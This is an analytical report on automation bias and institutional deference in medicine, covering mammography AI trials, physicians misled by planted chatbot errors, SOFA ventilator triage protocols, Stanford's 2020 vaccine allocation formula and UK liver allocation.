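Interval cancers are the most relevant outcome for omission errors. Gommers and colleagues define them as cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI gave no warning, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. It had slightly fewer, with a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The difference could be due to chance, and the interval doesn't rule out an increase of up to 18%. The AI group also didn't have more false alarms, as it probably would have if radiologists had often accepted wrong marks.

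MASAI's results therefore make it unlikely that over-reliance cancelled out the benefits of this AI in this programme. They don't rule out over-reliance, because the trial's main outcomes were cancers and workload, not how often radiologists followed a wrong score. As Sánchez notes, the trial also didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

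The results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately used a set in which the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers. A real system seems to miss fewer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 87% of the cancers found at screening in a Norwegian sample. If the AI failed to flag the other 13%, and readers' detection of those fell by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's study, overall detection would fall by about 4 points. A gain of about 5 points on the flagged cancers would offset that. The estimate is rough, because the software may still have marked cancers that it scored below 10.

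MASAI tested a form of institutional deference to AI as well as radiologists' trust in it, because the programme's policy used the AI's score to assign each woman's mammogram one reader or two. A written guideline could also assign second readers, for example by age and breast density, but the trial compared the AI only with double reading for everyone.

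## Physicians shown wrong diagnoses and false patient classes by AI

Physicians diagnose less accurately when an AI chatbot gives them wrong advice, even if they have had AI training and are free to ignore it. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians scored 84.9% when all of the chatbot's advice was correct and 73.3% when half of it contained errors. In two later experiments, physicians accepted an AI's false classification of patients, and in one of them they rated a useless treatment as fairly effective. None of these studies included a comparison group that received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so it is unclear how much of the harm depended on the source being a machine.

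### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult ordinary references and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

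Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Accepting them would therefore be over-reliance.

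Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the answers. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results:

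| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, both too large to be due to chance.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled group scored about 23 points lower on the other three, which accounts for the whole 11.6-point gap in the overall score. That assumption seems reasonable, because *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes an earlier study in which seeing correct or incorrect suggestions first did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

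NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Wrong advice could mislead only those who read it, so their loss would be nearer 33 points (23 / 0.7) than the overall 23.

But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 23-point gap doesn't show how much the wrong advice lowered physicians' scores. On the same assumption, the misled group scored about 62% on the three flawed cases. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the wrong advice lowered their scores by 13 points. If they would have scored 60%, it did no harm on average, and the whole gap came from the help that the other group received. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help physicians more when the physicians have had AI training, as these had, so the benefit of right advice could account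 for much of the gap.

A textbook with errors would probably have misled the physicians less. A textbook describes a disease and the reader has to decide whether the patient has it, while the chatbot diagnosed the particular patient. That difference has little to do with trust in machines, so a closer comparison would be the same text signed by a colleague. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured AI writing worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly, and a senior colleague's letter can be just as fluent. In Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was attributed to a human or an AI. If the same holds for written diagnoses, much of the loss in Pakistan would have occurred whoever had supplied the confident wrong answers.

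### An accuracy reminder and a traffic light

The same researchers then tested a way to reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations were wrong for everyone. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

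According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to set the lights using confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 80% of the time, an average rating of 73% would give a red light and an average of 90% would give an orange one.

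Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. The cues could have produced this average by raising scores about 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and having no effect on the others. They could also have produced it by raising scores about 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lowering them about 5 points on the others, because an orange light made physicians doubt a sound recommendation.

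The overall score can't be used to tell the two patterns apart, but the difference would matter a great deal in a hospital, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. If one in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points. The second would lower it by 2.5 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5), so cues that helped in the trial would make diagnosis worse.

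The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones, because other models may easily spot errors that the researchers wrote into the advice. Models that learned from similar material could share ChatGPT's own mistakes and give them a reassuring colour, and one of the three judges was GPT-5.1 itself.

Physicians received the general reminder and the light for each case together, so it is unclear which one helped. The Danish doctors in Huang's experiment used an AI poorly even though they knew its exact sensitivity and specificity, which is a reason to suspect that the reminder helped less than the light.

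A physician who reconsiders a diagnosis because a warning light is red is still following an automated system, so the improvement may reflect better-placed reliance on machines as much as independent thinking. A pharmacist or senior doctor who marked the doubtful recommendations might have had the same effect, as might a list of errata for a faulty textbook. The trial compared the lights only with no warning, so it did not test these alternatives.

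### Patients sorted into false classes

Physicians who use a wrong classification for long enough should be able to discover the mistake from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers told 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another about a made-up disease and a new treatment whose effectiveness was unproven. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients into those with high and low sensitivity to the treatment.

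Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 from each class, with no information except the AI's label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the treatment's effectiveness for each class from 0 to 100.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both classes, and in the second it did nothing for either:

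| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "high sensitivity" patients far more often and believed that the treatment worked better for them. In the first experiment, the drug was effective, but the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "low sensitivity" class than in the "high sensitivity" class. Treatment would have raised each of these patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

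In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability was clearly related to how much its misleading labels influenced whom they treated.

### The causal illusion

To find out whether a treatment works, a physician has to compare two groups:

effect = recovery rate if treated − recovery rate if untreated

In the second experiment, this was 70% − 70% = 0 for both classes. Suppose a physician in that experiment treats 20 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 10 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and that exactly 70% recover in every group:

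| AI's class | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) | 0 |
| Low sensitivity | 10 | 7 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0 |

The treatment was useless, as the 21 people who recovered without it show. But a physician who remembers only the patients who recovered after treatment will recall 14 successes in the first class and 7 in the second. To that physician, the treatment appears to work in both classes, and to work better where the AI predicted it would. The first class has twice as many successes only because the physician followed the AI and treated twice as many patients there.

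Psychologists call this a causal illusion, a belief that one thing causes another when the two merely occur together often. The illusion is strongest when both the supposed cause and the outcome are common. For example, many people who take a remedy for a cold feel better within a week, and few find out how quickly they would have recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues chose the high recovery rate in the second experiment because earlier research had shown that high rates encourage the illusion.

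The physicians had enough information to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as their ratings implied. In the second experiment, they left an average of about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and about 18 of those would have recovered.

The physicians' ratings hardly reflected whether the treatment worked. Although its true effect fell from 50 points to zero between the experiments, the average rating fell by only two points for one class and four for the other. For the "high sensitivity" patients, the ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. This fits the idea that physicians judged the treatment by how treated patients fared and gave little thought to untreated patients. Some may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who get better.

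The AI's labels can't explain the whole mistake. Causal illusions also occur without computers, and these physicians might have overrated the treatment even if nobody had classified the patients. The labels account for the difference between the classes, which was 18 points in the first experiment and about 20 in the second.

### False classes from a textbook or a colleague

The same group came closest to a comparison with a non-AI source in two earlier experiments, from 2025. They gave anonymous internet users the same task without explicitly saying that an AI had made the classification, and found the same pattern. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require an AI label. But these participants weren't physicians, so the label could still have made the physicians' errors larger or smaller.

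Vinas and colleagues also note that physicians learn to work within established guidelines and classifications, and to challenge them only for a strong reason. This is usually sensible, since a guideline rests on far more patients than one doctor will see. A physician who had read in a textbook that some patients respond poorly to a drug would probably also have given them less of it. On this view, the physicians treated the AI's labels as they would any official protocol. The researchers still suspect that a false classification does more harm when it is attributed to an AI, but they didn't test this.

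Whether the physicians' deference was reasonable depends partly on what they assumed about the system. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated it, so many may have assumed it was sound. They also knew nothing else about the disease, whereas real patients have histories and test results that might expose a wrong label. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been a sensible response to uncertainty, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. The participants were users of a survey website who said they were doctors, which the researchers couldn't independently confirm.

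Dietvorst's participants could see each of the model's mistakes, but the physicians could not tell from any single patient that a label was wrong. A "low sensitivity" patient who recovered could be an exception, so the error could be detected only by comparing recovery rates across many patients. After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. A false classification in a printed guideline would be just as hard to detect.

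### When following the AI helps

Physicians' willingness to change their minds helps when the advice is right. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, received advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. The share of correct answers rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

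Much of the gain came from the triage question. At first, only 12% of physicians gave the answer the researchers had based on the medical evidence, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. They could consult anything except a language model before answering, so they already had access to guidelines. The AI gave them an answer for this patient without a search, much as prescribing software does when it applies a printed rule.

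The trial is weaker evidence for AI assistance than its design suggests. The researchers randomised which patient the physicians saw, not whether they received AI advice, and no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without AI advice. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from a second look at the question. The trial also used only one case.

When Goh and colleagues put the case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, the newer version sometimes recommended the stress test, which the study counted as wrong. Physicians who were as open to this version's advice might have changed their answer from the emergency department, which was correct, to the stress test.

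A colleague's view might also have influenced the physicians. Goh and colleagues took the video from a 2021 study by Damon Centola and others, in which sharing answers in a network reduced racial and gender bias in clinicians' recommendations. Nobody has randomly assigned physicians to see the same advice on this case from either peers or an AI, although the materials for such a test exist.

Physicians can also underuse a good system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning, even though the model alone did better than the physicians. A hospital that discouraged physicians from relying on AI in general might therefore prevent some errors like those in Pakistan but also miss some correct diagnoses.

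Evidence from real clinics is less alarming than the planted errors would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, examined whether physicians were copying an AI's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the AI's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the overall pattern would hardly have changed if physicians had accepted a few wrong assessments among many sound ones.

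## Ventilator triage scores and Stanford's vaccine formula

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals used point systems to plan who would get scarce ventilators and vaccines. People objected to these systems whether they were called guidelines or algorithms. Disability-rights groups complained about written ventilator guidelines in several states. At Stanford, doctors protested against a staff vaccination formula that the hospital called an algorithm, and the hospital dropped it the same evening. Anyone with the right figures could have worked out either system's scores by hand, without machine learning. Calling Stanford's formula an algorithm let managers blame it, but doesn't seem to have made the doctors trust it.

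### From organ failure to a priority group

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. Intensive care doctors devised it in the 1990s to describe how ill patients were, not to choose between them.

The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) shows how a hospital could use SOFA to ration ventilators. Take a 60-year-old woman who has COVID-19 pneumonia and heart failure with symptoms, and who needs a ventilator:

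| Organ system | Measure | Her result | SOFA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | 150 | 3 |
| Blood clotting | Platelets, in thousands per microlitre | 120 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, in mg/dL | 0.9 | 0 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs to raise it | Normal, no drugs | 0 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 to 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, in mg/dL | 1.5 | 1 |

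Her SOFA score is 5. The protocol converts this into an allocation score, on which lower is better. A SOFA score below 6 counts as 1 point, 6 to 9 as 2, 10 to 12 as 3, and anything higher as 4. Patients get 2 more points for a major illness, such as her heart failure, that makes them less likely to survive a critical one, or 4 more for a condition that usually causes death within a year. Her allocation score is 1 + 2 = 3.

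Patients who score 1 to 3 go into the red group, which has the highest priority for ventilators. Those with 4 to 6 are orange and those with 7 or 8 are yellow. The blue group comes last. It is for patients with catastrophic conditions, such as burns that are at least 90% likely to kill them. The team reassesses everyone every 72 hours.

If a group has more patients than ventilators, a lottery decides who gets one. The working group considered favouring younger patients instead, but rejected this on ethical and legal grounds. It also decided against ranking patients by exact score, because a one-point difference in SOFA score is a poor guide to who will survive.

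The protocol includes factors other than predicted survival. It subtracts 4 points from the scores of patients who are at least 24 weeks pregnant, and it gives health staff and other "critical workers" a temporary exemption and then a deduction.

### Who applied the score and who could appeal

Under the plan, rotating triage officers would have applied the score instead of the patient's own doctor. These officers were to be physicians experienced with critically ill patients, and each would ideally work with another clinician and an administrator. This separation would have let the treating doctor keep acting for the patient.

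Triage officers had little discretion. Under the plan, they had to apply the criteria uniformly and, in general, let nothing else affect the decision. Only the treating doctor or another licensed staff member caring for the patient could file an appeal, not the family. The only permitted ground was that the team had applied the policy incorrectly, for example by adding up the score wrongly. A review committee would then recalculate the score, ideally within 30 minutes. The committee also had to review every decision to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another.

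This is institutional deference written into a guideline that people apply. A doctor can usually override a drug alert by choosing a reason from a menu, but a triage officer could not override a correctly calculated score. A hospital can therefore require staff to follow a rule strictly without automating it.

The working group called its document guidelines and the scoring procedure an "algorithm", and it encouraged hospitals to build software to collect and tabulate the scores, so it didn't treat guidelines and algorithms as opposites either. The document is a plan, so it shows how much obedience the group wanted but not how much it would have got.

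### Triage teams in simulations

Clinicians who rehearsed triage by discussion, without adding up points, worried about behaving like machines. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 clinicians and ethicists who took part in 12 simulations in Washington State between December 2020 and February 2021. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with ethics experience. The teams read brief, anonymised patient records and placed each patient in one of five groups according to the chance of survival.

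The researchers observed the sessions and interviewed 21 participants. Many had misgivings about judging patients they couldn't see. Clinicians missed looking at a patient through the door, which they said told them things that were hard to put into numbers. An ethicist who was also a nurse objected that somebody else had already decided which facts were relevant. Others found it hard to set aside a patient's likely quality of life, although their task was only to predict survival.

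As a session went on, teams decided faster and made less effort to imagine the person behind the record. One emergency physician described the later decisions as "clearer, but also colder". Another said, "We could just have a computer do this work", but that they had deliberately chosen not to because of the human connection. This physician thought that thinking like an algorithm out of tiredness or haste would defeat the purpose of having people decide.

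A computer could do nearly all of the California protocol's arithmetic once someone had entered the test results and diagnoses. It would have had more trouble with the Washington task, because the teams had no formula for turning a record into a prognosis. But the physician's point was moral and applies to both. A third emergency physician said that struggling with a decision honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not.

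That struggle made decisions less consistent. When unsure, teams tended to choose the more hopeful group, and they sometimes moved a patient up or down for reasons, such as pregnancy, that had little to do with the question they were meant to answer. Two patients with the same chance of survival could therefore end up in different groups. Many participants accepted this argument and said they should follow the agreed rules even where they disagreed with them.

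The rules were also a comfort. One doctor was glad that others had already worked out the framework, and Butler and colleagues suggest that team members may feel less personally responsible if they see themselves as one part of a larger process. Evidently, people can hand some of their responsibility to a rule on paper, not just to software. But the study had no group that used software, and the participants knew that no patient would die because of their choices.

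### Accuracy and disability

Critics of SOFA doubt that it predicts death well enough to decide who gets a ventilator. In a 2021 *JAMA* letter, Robert Raschke and colleagues reported that it barely beat chance among ventilated patients with COVID-19 pneumonia, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Age alone scored 0.66. One reason may be that these patients all have failing lungs, and many have little else wrong that SOFA would detect.

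The dispute continued after the first waves of the pandemic. In a debate reported by CHEST Physician, Chenell Donadee, who directs intensive care services at the University of Pittsburgh, defended scores like SOFA as practical and consistent. She argued that a rule with some evidence behind it was better than one with none. Randy Wax, a Canadian critical care doctor, replied that scores had predicted deaths inaccurately in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. He called for more automation, saying that hospitals could quickly develop a new score for each new disease if they pooled their data in software. A third speaker, Naomi George, thought prognostic scores could be useful only after a radical overhaul.

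In March 2020, disability-rights groups began filing complaints with the federal health department's civil rights office about triage plans in states including Washington and Alabama. Alabama withdrew an older plan that had named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. A SOFA score can also disadvantage disabled patients, but this is harder to notice than the obvious wrong of excluding people by diagnosis.

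Suppose the woman in the example has been unable to speak since birth. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives 5 points for normal speech and 1 for none, so a team that applied it literally would score her at 11 instead of 15. That raises her SOFA score from 5 to 7 and her allocation score from 3 to 4. She drops from the red group to the orange one, although her chance of surviving pneumonia hasn't changed. In later agreements with the civil rights office, some states promised to adjust such scores for patients with disabilities.

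The California protocol could penalize patients on dialysis twice for poor kidney function. Their creatinine may be high enough to add 4 SOFA points, and the protocol then adds 2 allocation points for needing dialysis. The Danish doctors who counted a dipstick result twice made a similar mistake, but the California protocol's double counting is part of the rule.

The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group tried to meet these objections. Its plan did not exclude anyone because of a diagnosis, gave no points for expected quality of life, and forbade hospitals to reallocate patients' personal home ventilators. It still added 2 points for very severe disability caused by dementia, stroke or a similar condition, reasoning that such disability predicts death from critical illness. People who accept scoring patients on their predicted survival may still doubt that prediction.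 The working group also cited a warning in Maryland's guidelines that favouring long-term survival could harm poorer people and people of colour, who are more likely to already have serious illnesses.

None of these objections depends on a computer. People distrusted the written plans because of what they measured and whom they would put last.

### Stanford's formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to set the order in which its staff would receive the Pfizer vaccine. Wamsley's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents were included in the first round of 5,000 doses. Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that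 higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients had taken their places. One resident pointed out that hospitals called on residents to put breathing tubes into patients while some senior doctors joined by video.

A slide setting out the formula soon became public. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) confirmed with the hospital that the slide was genuine. Each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, and people with higher scores went first. As BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and other reports describe it, the score combined points for:

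- age, with extra points for the youngest staff (about 25 and under) and the oldest (about 65 and over)
- how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job and department
- the percentage of positive COVID-19 tests in that job and department
- the share of all Stanford's COVID-19 tests that came from people in that job
- the California Department of Public Health's guidelines

The second and third items look almost the same, and reporters couldn't find out how they differed. The fourth is an odd measure of risk, because a job with thousands of workers will account for more tests than a job with fifty, even if both are equally dangerous.

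The points for each item are not clear enough to calculate two exact scores, but the comparison can be made item by item. Take a 29-year-old resident in the emergency department and a 68-year-old senior doctor who has been seeing patients by video from home:

| Item | Resident, 29 | Senior doctor, 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No extra points | Extra points for being over 65 |
| Infections and positive tests in job and department | Possibly few points, if the hospital had no fixed department on record | Points for the doctor's usual department, even while working from home |
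| Share of all tests | Depends on the total for residents | Depends on the total for senior doctors |
| State guidelines | Should favour the resident, but the weight is unclear | Should count for less, but the weight is unclear |
| Current contact with COVID-19 patients | Apparently not counted | Apparently not counted |

If the two had equal scores on everything else, the senior doctor would have ranked first because of her age. The resident needed enough extra points for job and department to overtake her. But residents rotate between units, and according to the AI Incident Database, information about them was missing, so they may not have received full credit for working in dangerous places.

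Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, use a similar example of a 68-year-old clinician working remotely. They conclude that the formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths more than infections. That aim is defensible, and it could favour the older doctor even if she worked from home. If the resident were ten times as likely to catch the virus, but the senior doctor were fifty times as likely to die if infected, the senior doctor would be at greater risk of death. But any retired person of her age would also be at greater risk, and these doses were for people whose work put them in danger.

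### Why only seven residents were in the first round

Most residents ranked just too low to get one of the available doses. The chair of paediatrics, Mary Leonard, wrote that most residents and fellows were within the first 10,000 places. Only 5,000 doses arrived, and the hospital's leaders hadn't realised that age would keep almost all the residents out of the first 5,000 places.

A majority of 1,300 is at least 650 people. If they had been spread evenly over those 10,000 places, about 325 would have been in the first 5,000. But residents are similar in age and do similar jobs, so they probably had similar scores, and a single cut-off could exclude nearly all of them. A small change in the weight given to age might have moved hundreds of them across it.

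The formula also changed the guideline it was supposed to apply. CDPH (2020), the state health department, recommended that hospitals consider workers' risk factors "in sequence", starting with exposure to the virus at work and considering age only afterwards. On that reading, the resident goes before the doctor at home, and age decides only between people who are equally exposed. Stanford instead added the factors together, so enough points for age could outweigh less exposure. The state's age groups also favoured older people throughout, with no bonus for under-25s.

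A hospital that turns a list of priorities into a weighted sum has written a new rule, even if it uses the same facts, so Stanford is not a case of one rule in two forms. Niraj Sehgal, the hospital's chief medical officer, said that other hospitals' models used similar variables and that different weights would put different groups first. This describes the problem fairly, but Stanford's leaders had chosen the weights.

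A simple trial would have exposed the result. Andrew Beam, a Harvard researcher quoted by Ross and Brodwin, suggested asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then checking who ranked highest. Beam thought the developers may have skipped this step because they understood every item and assumed the total would work as intended. If so, they were overconfident because the formula was simple, which differs from the usual worry that people trust automated rules they can't understand.

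### A reported error and a list that stood

Stanford's leaders may have known about the problem before they released the list. The chief residents wrote on Thursday, 17 December, that the error had come to light on Tuesday and that the leadership had decided not to revise the plan. Sehgal declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether the leaders had known of an error in the formula. He said the first lists were drafts for review that people had published and taken as final, and that the hospital had begun correcting them on Thursday morning.

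According to the residents, managers let a result stand after learning it was wrong, while Sehgal's account is that a draft became the decision because nobody stopped it. Either would be institutional deference, but neither shows that anyone trusted the formula. The hospital had planned a photo opportunity for the first vaccinations on Friday, and managers in a hurry might just as readily have released a faulty list drawn up by a committee.

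More than 100 residents and fellows protested that Friday, and the hospital apologised and changed its approach the same evening. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the hospital immediately replaced the formula with a queue. One resident waited 90 minutes for an injection before the day's doses ran out.

The hospital then asked department heads to list the people at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. A new plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units at the top, and still took some account of age and health. Stanford had replaced its formula with another rule, which was closer to the state's guideline.

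Nearby hospitals had used simpler rules from the start. At the University of California, San Francisco, a group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in the most dangerous areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. At least one surgeon there got an early appointment by lottery. Kaiser Permanente, another large health system, said it never considered an algorithm because experts needed to be involved in the decision. But Analytics India Magazine's *Scapegoating Algorithms* reports that ethicists and infectious disease specialists had worked on Stanford's formula for weeks.

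### What the word "algorithm" did

When Stanford's managers blamed an "algorithm," they made a human choice sound like a malfunction. Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, told the protesters, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Nothing suggests that the computer added up the scores wrongly. People had given age too much weight for the number of doses they had, and it would have been more accurate for Morrison to say that the hospital had ranked the residents too low.

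Managers also called the algorithm very complex, implying that nobody could have foreseen the result, although it fitted on a slide. In Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), Karen Hao, who covered the case for *MIT Technology Review*, says that researchers even argued about whether such simple rules should be called an algorithm. The formula was opaque to residents mainly because the hospital hadn't shown it to them. Publication can remove that kind of opacity, and outsiders began finding faults in the formula as soon as they saw the slide.

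One protester shouted "Algorithms suck!", accepting the managers' account of what had gone wrong, but the chief residents did not accept it. In their letter, they insisted on "a human responsibility of oversight over such algorithms". They also blamed "resident disempowerment" (quoted in Mad in America's *Stanford Algorithm Fails to Deliver Appropriate Healthcare*), meaning that residents had little say in the hospital's decisions generally. A committee without residents could have overlooked them even without a formula.

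Hao argues that people tend to see an algorithm as separate from human decisions and therefore unbiased. OneZero's opinion piece *Black Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* similarly describes Stanford's explanation as an excuse from a time when the public thought of code as objective. Perceived objectivity could protect the people who designed a rule after it fails. It is doubtful that this happened at Stanford, because reporters and researchers quickly rejected the explanation. The physician Ziad Obermeyer said that "no one should hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'" when they had designed it. But nobody measured how much the public blamed the managers, or how much more it would have blamed a committee.

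The managers may not have been trying to escape blame. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of bioinformatics, thought they were well-meaning people who had wanted data to guide them and had made an honest mistake. The label can also mislead people who have nothing to hide. The AI Incident Database lists the technique as machine learning but describes a rules-based formula.

### Why the two cases are not a controlled comparison

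The ventilator protocol and Stanford's formula differed in almost everything besides their names, so these cases don't show that people accept guidelines and reject algorithms, or that managers obey algorithms and question guidelines. The ventilator protocol was a published plan for patients, with trained officers and a route of appeal. Stanford's formula ranked employees, who first learned how it worked from its results. The excluded group could also easily see the outcome, since 1,300 colleagues could compare their results, while a patient in the orange group would have had no such evidence.

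Clerks with calculators would have produced the same list from Stanford's formula. A clerk might have noticed the names of doctors who were working from home, but might also have assumed that the committee had its reasons. Researchers could give managers the same draft list, tell half of them that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a committee's guideline, and count how many in each group checked it before release. They could also describe the same failure under both labels and ask people whom they blamed.

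### A US rule that covers both

American anti-discrimination law now treats automated rules and human guidelines alike when hospitals use them to make decisions about patients. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed applying this explicitly to "clinical algorithms". Its 2024 final rule replaced that phrase with "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as automated or non-automated tools that support clinical decisions. The rule therefore covers a SOFA chart on paper just as it covers software that calculates the same score.

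Hospitals must not discriminate through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. A hospital with a protocol like California's would have to examine the 2 points for severe neurological disability, whether a nurse or a computer added them.

These duties were in force at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's protections for gender identity but left the duties on decision tools in place. The rule probably wouldn't have helped Stanford's residents, because it covers patient care and the formula ranked staff.

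## The formula that offers donor livers in the United Kingdom

Since March 2018, a formula has decided who gets the first offer of many donor livers in the United Kingdom. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, but a larger share of livers went to older patients. Before the formula, adults of different ages had similar chances of a transplant within a year of joining the list. Among those who joined in 2023/24, 72% of people aged 60 or over had a transplant within a year, compared with 49% of people aged 25 to 39. Surgeons can turn down a liver for a patient but can't change the patient's rank. They follow the formula because national policy requires it, whether or not they trust it.

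### From local choice to a national ranking

Surgeons take livers from donors after brain death, while a ventilator keeps blood flowing to the organ, or after circulatory death, once the heart has stopped. The national policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), estimates that circulatory death roughly doubles the risk that the transplanted liver will fail. The 2018 change affected only livers from donors after brain death.

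Before then, the most urgent patients and a few special groups were offered livers first, as Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The next offer went to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital, and doctors there chose the patient. If they turned the liver down, it was offered to other centres in rota order. Centres ranked their own patients by need, using the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula based on a few blood tests, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

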